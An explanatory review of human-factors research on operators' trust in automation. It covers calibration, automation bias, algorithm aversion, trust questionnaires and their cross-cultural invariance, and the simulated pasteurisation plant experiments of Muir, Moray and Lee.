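# What makes operators trust automated systems, and whether the answer holds across groups of users

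## What it means to trust a machine the right amount

Trust in automation is a topic in human factors, the field in which psychologists and engineers study how people work with technical systems. It concerns operators, the people who run or supervise a system and must decide when to step in. Pilots, railway signallers, and radiologists who read scans alongside a computer's suggestions are all operators. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that researchers still cite for its definitions, defines automation as any technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes.

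Operators can trust an automated system too much or too little. When the automated navigation of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. Researchers therefore do not treat high trust as a goal in itself, but look for trust that matches the machine's capabilities. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) make the same point about medical AI in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*.

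### Trust, reliance and calibration

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that a system will help achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. By this definition, an operator who could check every output without effort, or who would lose nothing if the machine failed, would not need to trust it.

Reliance is the behaviour of using a system's output or leaving the system in control. Researchers who work on alarms use the word more narrowly, to mean taking no action while the alarm is silent, and call acting on an alert compliance. In the scheme that Lee and See adopt, beliefs about a machine shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow, which they often don't.

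How much people rely on an automated system doesn't always match how much they trust it. A driver who trusts a navigation app completely may leave it off for a ten-minute trip to a friend's house because typing in the address takes more effort than it saves. The same driver, lost in a strange city with a child crying in the back, may follow an app that has already been wrong twice because there is no time to look for anything better. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it is worth. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) notes that people under very high workload are likely to rely on an automated assistant even when they don't trust it.

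In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which students underestimated an automated aid's accuracy but still relied on it too much. Eighty undergraduates flew a simulated aircraft, keeping a target centred with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. Skitka told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right. The aid's directives were correct 94% of the time, and the students' average estimate was about 82%. Yet on the six occasions when a directive contradicted the instruments, they followed it 3.92 times on average. An accuracy estimate is a belief, not the attitude that Lee and See call trust, and the students, who were fulfilling a course requirement, had little to lose from a mistake. Still, the result suggests that it is risky to infer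 people's trust from their behaviour, or to predict their behaviour from a questionnaire.

Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Trust that exceeds capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short is distrust. Lee and See add two properties that calibration does not capture. Resolution is how finely trust separates good systems from bad ones. An operator who trusts an excellent system and a mediocre one almost equally has poor resolution, even if that level of trust is right on average. Specificity is whether a person trusts the right function at the right moment, as when a pilot trusts an autopilot in level flight but watches it closely in a mode that has given trouble.

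Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that calibration makes sense only where the user's goals stay fixed and someone can establish whether the machine was right. In their example, a hiker asks an AI tool for a path, and it correctly identifies the shorter one. The hiker takes that path and is hurt in a storm because it has no shelter. The hiker's trust was accurate, but the decision was still poor. This objection has less force for a collision warning, which can be judged right or wrong at least in hindsight, than for open-ended advice in medicine or law.

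### Misuse, disuse and their relatives

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley named two failures of reliance, misuse (relying on automation when one should not) and disuse (failing to use it when one should). They also described abuse, in which designers and managers automate a job without regard for how this affects human performance. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse.

In their account, false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and even a good alarm produces many of them when faults are rare. Suppose a fault is present in one hour out of a thousand, and the alarm catches every fault but also sounds in 1% of the normal hours. Over a thousand hours it will sound about eleven times, and about ten of those alarms will be false. Designers who look only at the 1% rate will not see why operators switch the alarm off.

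Automation bias is a form of misuse in which people follow wrong automated advice (a commission error) or miss a problem because the system did not flag it (an omission error). The 3.92 wrong directives in Skitka's experiment were commission errors. For omissions, Skitka compared the two halves of the sample on six events that the aid failed to announce. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of them on average, and students who had never had an aid missed 0.18. Over all 100 events, though, the aided students gave more correct responses (88.67 against 83.68), so an aid can create a new kind of error and still be worth having. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, use the term more loosely, for any tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations. The narrower sense is useful because an experimenter can count the errors.

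Algorithm aversion is a form of disuse in which people reject automated advice that is good enough to accept. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named it in *Algorithm Aversion*. In the first of their five studies, 361 people played an admissions officer and forecast how well business students would do. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts and saw the true result after each one. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would decide a bonus of up to $10. Across the studies, people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had watched it beat a human forecaster. Dietvorst and colleagues propose that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake.

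Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled two decades of experiments on consumers and found that they were, on average, slightly averse to AI, though this depended heavily on context. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) summarises another meta-analysis, of 163 studies, which found that people tend to prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and see no need for personal treatment. Otherwise, they tend to prefer a human.

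Differences between the experiments may explain much of the apparent contradiction between automation bias and algorithm aversion. Dietvorst and colleagues showed people the model's errors one by one, then asked them to make a single choice in a survey. Skitka's students were tracking a moving target with a joystick, and the aid's advice was the easiest thing to act on.

### What people judge in a machine

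Lee and See divide the information behind trust into three categories. Performance is what the automation does, including how reliable, predictable and capable it has been. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the operator is using it for that purpose.

For the navigation app, performance is how often it has predicted the arrival time correctly. Process is whether it uses live traffic reports or only a stored map. Purpose is what the app was designed for. An app designed for cars may have an excellent record and a sound method, but a lorry driver would still be wrong to trust it, because it can send the lorry down a lane with a low bridge.

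Trust that rests only on a machine's record, on how it works, or on its purpose tends to be fragile. An operator who knows only the record has no other reason to trust the machine after its first serious failure, while one who also knows how it works can limit the doubt to the conditions that caused the failure. Trust can also form before an operator has seen much of a machine's performance. Lee and See cite an experiment in which operators read a description of what the automation was for and began with high trust based on that purpose.

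The scheme comes largely from research on trust between people, where purpose means loyalty or goodwill. Lee and See acknowledge that machines have neither. For a machine, purpose instead means what its designers intended, which operators know only if someone has told them.

### Dispositional, situational and learned trust

The headings above concern the machine. Most researchers organise the other possible influences on trust using Hoff and Bashir's *Trust in automation* (2015), a review of 127 studies from 2002 to 2013, which divides trust into three layers. Dispositional trust, also called propensity to trust, is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation, whatever the system. Situational trust depends on external circumstances (workload, risk, task difficulty) and internal ones (self-confidence, mood). Learned trust comes from knowledge and experience. *Trust Calibration in IDEs*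 (2024), which applies the model to programmers' tools, explains that learned trust has an initial part, built from reputation and similar systems before first use, and a dynamic part that changes during use.

The main candidate determinants fit into the layers roughly as follows.

| Determinant | Layer | How it might act |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Learned, during use | Successes and failures revise trust |
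| False alarms | Learned, during use | Needless alerts teach operators to discount the next one |
| Transparency | Learned, before and during use | Operators who can see how a system works can judge process as well as results |
| Training | Learned, before use | Instruction sets expectations about purpose and limits |
| Experience | Learned, before and during use | Older systems colour the first impression; the present one then corrects it |
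| Workload | Situational | Busy operators may rely on a system they do not trust |
| Risk | Situational | Higher stakes may push operators towards the machine or away from it |
| Self-confidence | Situational | Operators who trust their own skill more than the machine often work by hand |
| Culture | Dispositional | Shared norms shift the readiness to trust before any system is in view |
| Organisation | Unsettled | Rules, discipline and colleagues' opinions may act in any layer |

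Organisation is hard to classify. By culture, Hoff and Bashir meant national culture, but Pak, Rovira and colleagues (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust?*, point out that an army also has a culture, with its hierarchy and its habit of following rules. Workplaces also affect learned trust through gossip. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, false alarms slowed people's responses to warnings, but a rumour that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted the effect.

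People who trust automation readily do not necessarily misuse it. Lee and See report a study by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, who used a questionnaire to group people by their potential for complacency about automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, the high-potential group detected 53.4% of its failures and the low-potential group 18.7%, the reverse of what one would expect. Lee and See suggest that people who trust readily may also adjust their trust better, but they leave this idea to be tested.

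Experience does not calibrate trust by itself either. Ventura and colleagues had 418 people in the United Kingdom judge an AI system's assessments of 15 skin lesions, and their trust did not move steadily closer to the system's actual performance as they went along. However, the participants did not see the correct diagnoses, so the result may reflect the lack of feedback more than the effect of experience.

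### Whether a finding transfers

When an experiment shows that a determinant from the table affects trust, there are good reasons to doubt that the result will hold for other users and settings, even if features like reliability stay the same. Pak and colleagues observe that researchers commonly assume it will, an assumption they doubted.

Some of the evidence comes from students and other young adults. Skitka's participants were undergraduates, and the laboratory samples of Dietvorst and colleagues averaged 21 to 24 years of age. Several studies meant to inform the military used college students for convenience, though Pak and colleagues also describe most of the literature as work on specialised tasks with highly trained people. But studies of specialised equipment do not always recruit trained users. Aids for identifying targets in combat made up 31 of Hoff and Bashir's 127 studies, and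 students have stood in for soldiers in this area.

Trust also depends on the setting. Most of the experiments that Lee and See reviewed used microworlds, simplified simulations of real systems, and they caution that workplace trust grows out of procedures and long experience that laboratory sessions lack. They also advise researchers to verify findings before applying them to another culture. Much of the best-known work comes from American universities, and Hoff and Bashir found too little research on culture or age. Only 8 of their 127 studies examined ageing, and people draw conflicting conclusions from such work. Pak and colleagues cite evidence that older adults are more complacent with automation than younger ones, while *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) cites evidence that older adults' trust is better calibrated.

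The aerospace paper cites studies in which Mexican citizens were more likely than US citizens to trust automated decision aids, and Lee and See cite one in which pilots trusted and relied on automation more than students did. These findings show that groups differ in how much they trust automation, but not whether the same factors influence their trust, which is often more useful for a designer to know.

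In a hypothetical example of this distinction, two groups each use two aids, one that is right 80% of the time and one that is right 60% of the time, and rate their trust in each from 0 to 100. The ratings are not estimates of reliability, so 70 is not necessarily too low for the 80% aid. The example has three versions, in which group A's ratings stay the same and group B's change.

| | Trust in the 80% aid | Trust in the 60% aid | Effect of higher reliability |
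|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 70 | 50 | +20 |
| Group B, different level | 80 | 60 | +20 |
| Group B, different size of effect | 70 | 65 | +5 |
| Group B, different direction | 50 | 60 | −10 |

If the groups differ only in their level of trust, group B starts ten points higher but responds to reliability exactly as group A does. A designer can apply the finding that better reliability raises trust to both groups, but not a fixed cutoff such as "retrain anyone who scores above 75".

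A difference in the size of the effect is easier to miss. Both groups rate the 80% aid at 70, so a study that used only that aid would find no difference between them. But Group B rates the 60% aid only slightly lower, which is poor resolution in Lee and See's sense, and is more likely to keep following that aid when it should stop.

A reversal is hard to imagine for reliability but easier to imagine for other determinants of trust. Showing operators how a system works might reassure novices but worry experts who notice its shortcuts. Pooling the two groups can hide these opposite effects. Averaging group A with the reversed group B, in equal numbers, gives a trust score of 60 for the better aid and 55 for the worse, a small positive effect that neither group shows.

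## How trust is measured and whether a scale works in every group

The hypothetical groups in the last table rated their trust from 0 to 100, and comparing their ratings makes sense only if a 70 means the same thing in both groups. If people in group B avoid high numbers, they will look less trusting than people in group A even if they trust the system just as much. Most research on trust in automation depends on ratings like these, so the strength of a claim that a finding holds across groups depends on the quality of the questionnaire.

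### The Jian scale and its critics

The most widely used questionnaire first appeared in a report for the US Air Force, *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998). Jian and colleagues objected that earlier questionnaires rested on their designers' theories of trust, and tried to build one from the way people use words. Respondents rate 12 statements about a system from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Five are negative, such as "The system is deceptive", and seven are positive, such as "I am confident in the system".

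Jian and colleagues developed the 12 statements in three steps. First, seven graduate students of linguistics or English judged whether each of 138 words related to trust, and described trust and distrust in their own words. After cuts and additions, the list had 96 words. Then 120 students rated how closely each word related to trust or distrust, either between people, in automated systems or in general. Finally, 30 students rated the similarity of all 435 possible pairs among 30 of the words. The researchers grouped these words by similarity and based the statements on the groups. Every participant was a native speaker of English.

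These students rated words, but the finished scale consists of statements. Jian and colleagues did not report how they turned the words into statements, according to expert reviewers for *Trust in Automation* (2025), an entry in the HRI Scale Database, which catalogues questionnaires about robots and automation. It is unclear whether anyone tested the statements at the time. The reviewers also noticed that the word groups seem to be the ones for trust between people, not trust in machines. The 1998 report supports this for at least one statement, that the system "behaves in an underhanded manner". The statement is based on the words "sneaky" and "steal", which are next to each other in the diagram for trust between people. In the diagram for machines, "sneaky" is next to "misleading".

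A second criticism is that the scale treats trust and distrust as opposite ends of one line. Jian and colleagues concluded that they are because words rated high for trust were rated low for distrust (a correlation of about −0.95). But ratings of words don't show that people's answers about a real system will fall on one line, and later studies suggest that they don't. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025), 540 people in the United States read about AI applications such as a self-driving car and filled in the scale. Their answers formed two clusters, or factors, one for most of the negative statements and one for the positive ones. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues also found separate factors for trust and distrust in an online experiment with 1,485 people, and argue that the two are different things. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* is more cautious, because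 people may just respond differently to negatively worded questions.

If there are two factors, a single average can mislead. Suppose one operator answers 6 to all 12 statements, finding the system both reliable and suspicious. Once the researcher reverses the negative items, the average is 4.3. Another operator, who has no opinion, answers 4 throughout and averages 4.0. The averages are nearly the same, but only the first operator has a reason to keep checking the system.

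The scale also tends to produce favourable scores, as Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?* (2019), so an average above the midpoint may not mean that people trust a system. This bias matters less when researchers compare two systems using the same form, as long as it is about equal for both. The scale does register large differences. In the 2025 validation, people who read about a capable or honest system gave scores 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations higher than people who read about a poor one.

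### Shorter and newer questionnaires

Answering 12 questions interrupts an operator's work, so researchers typically wait until the end of a task or a block of trials. The 2025 validation therefore also produced a version with only three statements, about whether the respondent has confidence in the system, finds it reliable and can trust it. In two further studies with 362 people, this short version distinguished good systems from bad ones and predicted people's intentions about as well as the full scale. None of the three statements mentions integrity, but scores still fell when the described system lacked it. However, the participants only read about an AI system and said whether they would follow it, without having to act on its advice.

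Other questionnaires are based on a theory. Körber's questionnaire, reproduced in the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), has 19 items, several of which closely match Lee and See's categories. "The system works reliably" concerns performance, "The system state was always clear to me" concerns process, and "The developers are trustworthy" is close to purpose. Another item, "One should be careful with unfamiliar automated systems", concerns propensity to trust. A researcher who scores these parts separately can see which of them changed.

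The nine-item Human-Computer Trust Scale covers competence, benevolence, perceived risk and structural assurance (the belief that laws, contracts or physical safeguards protect the user). In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) tried to translate its scores into plain language. They showed 938 people short videos about facial recognition, for either policing or payments. Participants filled in the scale and chose one of seven phrases, from "I completely do not trust it" to "I trust it completely". The scores did not distinguish all seven phrases in both studies, so the researchers merged the phrases into four groups.

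Beltrão and colleagues treat the highest category as a possible sign of overtrust. This is hard to accept without a measure of what the system can do, because complete trust in a reliable system, such as a pocket calculator, is not a mistake.

### Ratings during a task

A questionnaire at the end of a session also misses how trust changed during it. Kraus and colleagues (2019), in *The more you know*, measured trust repeatedly during simulated automated drives, in which some participants experienced a malfunction. Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, put a five-point trust rating on a tablet in the cockpit of an F-16 simulator. The participants, 14 military pilots and 14 people with little or no flying experience, could enter a rating whenever they liked. After 45 seconds, the control blinked as a reminder.

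A record like this can show which event came just before a fall in trust. But giving ratings takes attention, and people may skip them at the busiest moments, which are often the most interesting. Frequent questions about trust may also make people more watchful.

It isn't always clear what a one-question rating measures, either. In the skin-lesion experiment by Ventura and colleagues, people rated how much they trusted the AI's prediction in each case, how trustworthy they thought it was and how accurate they thought it was. They had difficulty telling the three apart. A one-question rating may therefore capture general approval more than the attitude that Lee and See define.

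### What acceptance rates hide

Researchers can also measure trust by watching what people do. With an alarm, they need to measure compliance (acting when it sounds) separately from reliance (doing nothing while it is silent), because after many false alarms an operator may ignore the alerts but still take silence to mean that all is well.

For a system that gives advice, the usual measure is the share of recommendations that people accept. That share includes advice that matches what they were going to do anyway. An experimenter can identify these cases by asking for the operator's own answer first, but this changes the behaviour under study. Ventura and colleagues cite evidence that people over-rely on AI less often when they have to commit to an answer before seeing its advice.

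A more serious problem with acceptance rates is that they combine acceptance of good and bad advice. Suppose an aid gives 100 recommendations and 80 are right. Operator A accepts all 100, while operators B and C each accept a different set of 76.

| | Operator B | Operator C |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted, out of 80 | 72 (90%) | 60 (75%) |
| Wrong recommendations accepted, out of 20 | 4 (20%) | 16 (80%) |
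| Total accepted | 76 | 76 |
| Right advice accepted plus wrong advice rejected | 88 | 64 |
| Sensitivity | 2.1 | −0.2 |

B is good at telling right advice from wrong, while C would do better by copying A, who gets 80 decisions right without reading anything. The acceptance rate hides this difference because B and C both accept 76% of the advice, which is close enough to the aid's 80% accuracy to make both look well calibrated.

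The last row uses signal detection theory, a method for measuring how well people tell two kinds of event apart. It assumes that each recommendation gives the operator some impression of how sound it is, and that the operator accepts when the impression is strong enough. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impression from right advice and the average impression from wrong advice, in standard deviations:

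d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, with 50% at zero. For B, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(20%) is −0.84, so d′ is 2.12. For C, z(75%) is 0.67 and z(80%) is 0.84, so d′ is −0.17. An operator who could not tell right advice from wrong would have a d′ of zero, so C did slightly worse than that.

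The criterion, calculated from the same figures, measures how willing each operator is to accept advice in general. It is half the sum of the two z values with the sign reversed, so a more negative number means a greater willingness to accept. The criterion is −0.22 for B and −0.76 for C, so C is considerably more willing to accept advice, although both accept the same number of recommendations.

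Measuring sensitivity requires knowing which recommendations were wrong and having enough of them to analyse. An aid that is right 99% of the time gives only one error in 100 cases, so an experimenter may have to make it fail far more often than real equipment would, and the extra failures are likely to affect trust. A high sensitivity score may also have causes other than trust. For example, an experienced radiologist may reject wrong advice simply because the tumour is obvious.

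### Heart rate and gaze

Physiological measures are attractive in a cockpit because they don't require the operator to answer a question or make a visible decision. Scielzo and Lin gave participants a wrist sensor that recorded the skin's electrical activity and the pulse. The simulator's metal shell caused heavy data loss, and only the pulse signal was good enough to use. They used it to calculate heart-rate variability, the variation in time between heartbeats.

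Even a clean signal would be hard to interpret, because heart-rate variability also responds to workload, fear and physical effort, which can all change when an aid fails. Scielzo and Lin describe earlier work in which researchers trained a model to recognise trust from where operators looked, using the operators' own ratings as the correct answers. Such a model can estimate trust between ratings, but if the ratings measure trust poorly, the model will reproduce their errors.

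### Calibration is not the same as appropriate reliance

Trust calibration concerns an attitude and appropriate reliance concerns behaviour, but researchers often measure them in the same way. In the typical experiment, according to Benk and Sokol, researchers vary how trustworthy an AI tool is and record how much people rely on it. Some studies use the number of times people agree with the AI and follow it as a measure of calibration, while others use the same count to measure appropriate reliance.

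Operator B's decisions are mostly appropriate, but B might distrust the aid completely and accept only advice that matches what B has already worked out alone. If the task became too hard to work out alone, B might start rejecting good advice, and no one could have predicted this from the acceptance figures.

Benk and Sokol argue that the field needs more than better formal definitions. They discuss a framework by Guo and colleagues (2024) that defines good reliance using statistical decision theory. The framework assumes that the value of each outcome is known, that a rational user updates beliefs by Bayes' rule, and that there is a best possible result to compare against. Benk and Sokol argue that this works only when the decision problem is already settled, which it often isn't outside the laboratory. They make the same objection to Hullman and colleagues (2025), who hold that studies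 without such a framework can describe behaviour but cannot rigorously judge it.

The formal approach works for many of the systems in this field, such as alarms and target detectors, because the problem is settled enough. It also helps with the confusion Benk and Sokol criticize. If researchers can define appropriate reliance without mentioning trust, they have no good reason to present it as a measure of trust, which is an attitude they still need to measure separately.

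Ventura and colleagues measured calibration by comparing people's trust ratings, not their choices, with the AI's actual performance. But a trust rating isn't an estimate of accuracy. Someone who answers 60 out of 100 every time will look perfectly calibrated if the AI is right in 60% of cases, and badly calibrated if it is right in 80%. This may partly explain why the set of lesions people saw accounted for much more of the variation in calibration than what the researchers had told them about the AI did.

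### When two groups' scores are comparable

Measurement invariance is the property that a questionnaire measures the same thing in the same way in different groups. Researchers test it with a simple model of how a person answers each question:

answer = intercept + loading × trust + error

A question's loading is how far the answer moves when the person's trust changes by one point. Its intercept is the starting level of the answer, which reflects anything that makes a whole group answer higher or lower than another group at the same level of trust. For example, a translation that sounds stronger than the original would lower the intercept.

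The tests come in steps, and each one permits more comparisons than the one before.

| What is the same in each group | Technical name | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Which questions belong together | Configural invariance | Whether trust has the same parts |
| The loadings as well | Metric invariance | How strongly trust responds to something, such as reliability |
| The intercepts as well | Scalar invariance | Average levels of trust |

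Suppose people in two countries have the same trust in an aid, 3 points, and a question has a loading of 1 in both countries but an intercept of 1 in the first and 0.5 in the second. The average answers will be 4 and 3.5, and a researcher who compares them directly will wrongly conclude that the second country trusts the aid less. Now suppose the aid improves and trust rises by a point in both countries. The average answers also rise by a point, to 5 and 4.5, so the researcher can compare the effect of the improvement across the two countries, even though the averages themselves are not comparable.

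If the second country's loading were 0.5, its answers would rise by only half a point, and people there would seem less responsive to reliability than they are. A researcher needs equal intercepts to say that two groups differ in their level of trust, but equal loadings are enough to say that an effect is the same size in both, provided that the intercepts do not change when the aid changes.

A scale has partial invariance when tests show that most of its questions work the same way in every group but a few do not. Beltrão and colleagues report this for the Human-Computer Trust Scale across countries, and conclude that the scale can be used to study how trust relates to other things. They also warn against comparing scores from different studies, because the way a study presents a technology can affect the answers.

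### A scale for three countries

Chien (2016), in *The Influence of Cultural Factors on Trust in Automation*, set out to build a questionnaire that would work across cultures, starting with 110 items from eight existing instruments, including the Jian scale. In the first study, 45 students in Pittsburgh helped sort the items into those about automation in general and those about a particular system. Chien then added and removed items over two rounds with online workers (65 people, then 107), which left 50. Next, 311 students answered these items (100 at the US Army War College, 120 in Taiwan and 91 in Turkey). In the final round, 360 university students, 120 from each country, answered the questions before and after operating simulated drones. *Cross-Country Validation of a Cultural Scale in Measuring Trust in Automation* (Chien, Lewis and colleagues, 2015) also describes validation rounds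 that included Germans, but its final tests cover only the United States, Taiwan and Turkey.

The finished scale has two parts of nine items each. People answer the general part before the task. In the published version, its items are about smartphones and cover performance, process and context, for example whether a smartphone helps people do tasks with less risk. People answer the specific part after the task, and its items cover performance, process and purpose. Chien dropped purpose from the general part because the answers to its items were not consistent enough. Some of the remaining items, such as "GPS is user-friendly", seem to measure usability more than trust.

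Both parts had a similar structure in all three countries, and the loadings were nearly equal, with one exception in each part. In the general part, it was an item about achieving a higher level of performance, with a loading of 0.65 in Taiwan, 0.89 in the United States and 0.79 in Turkey. When Chien let this loading differ between countries, the remaining differences were not significant (p = 0.57). In the specific part, it was "GPS uses appropriate methods to reach decisions", and letting its loading differ left a borderline result (p = 0.050). Because the significance test is very sensitive to sample size, Chien prefers to judge by the change in an overall index of fit. By that criterion, the specific part is well within the limit and the general part is right at it.

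Another weakness is that the tests of the specific part use 420 sets of answers per country from the same 120 students, who rated the aids more than once. One person's answers tend to resemble each other, so the data contain less information than 420 sets from different people would.

Chien tested structure and loadings but not intercepts. Chien nevertheless concludes in the dissertation that researchers can use the scale to compare levels of trust between cultures, and Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2017), who deposited the data under the same title, call the scale robust across national cultures. The evidence supports comparing effects, with some caution about the two odd items, but does not establish that a lower average in one country means lower trust.

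The translations differ in ways that could affect scores. The English and Chinese versions of the general part refer to smartphones, but the Turkish version uses *cep telefonu*, the everyday term for any mobile phone. The English item "I am satisfied with the information" becomes roughly "the information is enough for me" in Turkish, which nearly repeats the item before it. Turkish students averaged 3.07 out of 5 on these process items and American students 4.02. Some of that gap may be a real difference in trust, but it is impossible to tell how much without testing the intercepts.

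Chien also compared the trust scores with behaviour. Students with higher scores slightly more often followed the suggestions of an aid that marked possible targets. The correlation was 0.14, which means that trust scores accounted for about 2% of the variation. It was 0.18 in the United States, 0.19 in Taiwan and 0.06 in Turkey, where it was not significant. For a second aid, which proposed new flight paths without explaining them, the correlation was highest in Turkey, at 0.44. The low Turkish figure for the first aid is therefore not evidence that trust generally matters less to what Turkish students do.

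### A scale for soldiers

Researchers can also write a questionnaire for one population and give up on comparing it with others. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* for US soldiers who may have to work with AI-enabled weapons. They argue that the general scales miss what trust means in battle and are based mainly on data from civilians or from young military personnel with little operational experience.

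The researchers wrote the questions with advice from experts at the military academy at West Point. Soldiers compared an AI system with a "battle buddy" on matters such as staying concealed, providing covering fire and not killing their own side. Some questions used a five-point scale, some were true or false, and others required a short written answer. In all, 114 soldiers took part in six events, from a table-top war game to live-fire exercises with armed drones and four-legged robots. At several events, soldiers answered before and after training, so the researchers could track how trust changed with experience.

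Mezzacappa and colleagues' first results came from a factor analysis of data from three of the events, which involved 67 soldiers. They found four factors. The first concerned whether the system works and follows the mission plan, the second whether it is negligent or dangerous, and the third how it compares with a soldier. The fourth made little sense, because positive questions about trust counted negatively towards it. The researchers say this version of the scale may not be a clear measure of trust. They partly blame confusing questions and questions that asked two things at once, and they plan to revise the scale.

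These soldiers have experience with real weapons, so they can say far better than students what trust in such a system involves. But a question about a battle buddy means little to a radiologist or a railway signaller, so even a good version of the scale could not show whether soldiers trust automation more than other people do. To compare groups, researchers would need to add a few general questions that every group can answer, and test whether the groups answer them in the same way.

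## Operators of a simulated dairy plant

A trust scale has to work the same way for everyone only if researchers want to compare groups. In one influential series of experiments, researchers instead followed a few people through many hours of work at a simulated pasteurisation plant and repeatedly asked how much they trusted its machinery. Muir and Moray published two of these experiments in 1996, using data from the 1980s. Lee and Moray ran others, and in reporting them first proposed the division into performance, process and purpose that Lee and See later revised.

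### The plant and its faults

Jieun Lee (2020) rebuilt Muir and Moray's simulated plant at the University of Tsukuba in Japan for *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*. Raw milk flows from a main vat through a pump and a heater to a three-way valve. The valve sends milk between 70 and 85°C to the output vat, cooler milk back to the main vat, and hotter milk, which has burnt, to waste. The operator tries to pasteurise as much milk as possible without letting the main vat run empty, because an empty vat shuts down the plant.

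The valve works by itself, and the operator controls the heater by hand. The operator can type in a flow rate for the pump or switch the pump to an automatic mode, which matches its flow rate to the milk entering the plant.

The experimenters gave the pump two kinds of fault. A control fault made it run at a different rate from the one requested, and a display fault made the screen show the wrong rate. The control and the display could each have no error, a constant error (10% too high in the Tsukuba version) or an error that varied at random, which made nine versions of the plant. Each operator ran each version four times. After every run, operators marked their trust in the pump on a 100-millimetre line.

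*A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) reports that Lee and Moray's simulated plant pasteurised orange juice. Operators rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each of 60 trials over three days. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (John Lee, 1992) describes four experiments with such a plant, which had three automatic controllers and both temporary and continuous faults. None of these studies used professional plant operators.

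### How trust fell, recovered and spread

Muir and Moray found that trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even if it had no effect on the plant's overall performance. In the Tsukuba results, for example, trust in the pump averaged 83 out of 100 when the display was accurate and 75 when it contained random errors.

In Lee and Moray's experiments, trust was lowest when a fault first appeared, then partly recovered even while the fault continued. The effect of a single fault lasted for several trials, so operators went on doubting a machine that was working properly again.

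Operators used automation they trusted and did the job by hand when they distrusted it. Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000), in *The dynamics of trust*, found the same pattern in similar simulations, and a weaker version when the partner was a person. At Tsukuba, trust correlated at 0.31 with the share of time in automatic mode and at −0.48 with the number of manual pump adjustments. These figures come from 324 runs by only nine people, so they are less certain than the number of runs suggests.

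The more operators trusted the automation, the less they monitored it, both in Muir and Moray's research and in John Lee's fourth experiment. This is a sensible way to divide attention, but the operators who trust the automation most are then the least likely to notice when it gets worse.

When one function of the pump was faulty, the operators in Muir and Moray's study also lost trust in its other function. They did not lose trust in an independent automatic component of the same plant, or in other systems. In Lee and See's terms, the operators' trust was only moderately specific.

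Operators can limit their distrust to the part that failed only if they can tell which part it was. Nine of the 12 Tsukuba students noticed a problem with the pump, but they could not tell control faults from display faults. Their separate ratings of the control and the display did not differ significantly between the nine plants, so the replication could not confirm that distrust spreads from one to the other. Later experiments with pilots and drone operators examine the use of several similar aids at once.

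### An equation for trust

Lee and Moray described the rise and fall of trust with a time-series model, which predicts a quantity from its own past and from other events:

T(t) = φ₁T(t−1) + A₁P(t) + A₁φ₂P(t−1) + A₂F(t) + A₂φ₃F(t−1) + a(t)

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| T(t) | Trust on the present trial |
| φ₁T(t−1) | The part of the previous trial's trust that carries over |
| A₁P(t) | The effect of present performance (the plant's output divided by its input) |
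| A₁φ₂P(t−1) | The further effect of performance on the previous trial |
| A₂F(t) | The effect of a fault on the present trial, with A₂ negative if faults lower trust |
| A₂φ₃F(t−1) | The further effect of a fault on the previous trial |
| a(t) | Random variation that nothing else in the equation explains |

Suppose that φ₁ is 0.6, φ₃ is zero, and a fault lowers trust by 2 points. The fault lasts for one trial, and performance stays the same. Trust will be 2 points below its usual level on that trial, then 1.2 points below, then 0.7, then 0.4, because 60% of the drop carries over from each trial to the next. If the fault continues, trust can partly recover through the performance terms, because operators who learn to work around the fault will get more out of the plant.

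The equation goes back only one trial. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, explain that Lee and Moray tried adding earlier trials, but this did not improve the fit. Older events still matter, but only through their effect on the previous trial's level of trust.

Raeth and Reising wanted to use Lee and Moray's equation to predict how much work a combat pilot would hand over to the automation. They added a term for danger and a longer memory, and made different predictions for experienced and inexperienced pilots. They based these additions on the literature and hoped to collect data from military pilots later, in a cockpit demonstration. Lee and Moray had fitted their model to ratings from a calm task, so there was little reason to expect the same numbers, or even the same terms, to work in combat. Rodriguez Rodriguez and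 colleagues object more generally that the model does not explain why trust should be a simple sum of these influences, and that it needs measures of performance and faults that other systems may not have.

### Trust minus self-confidence

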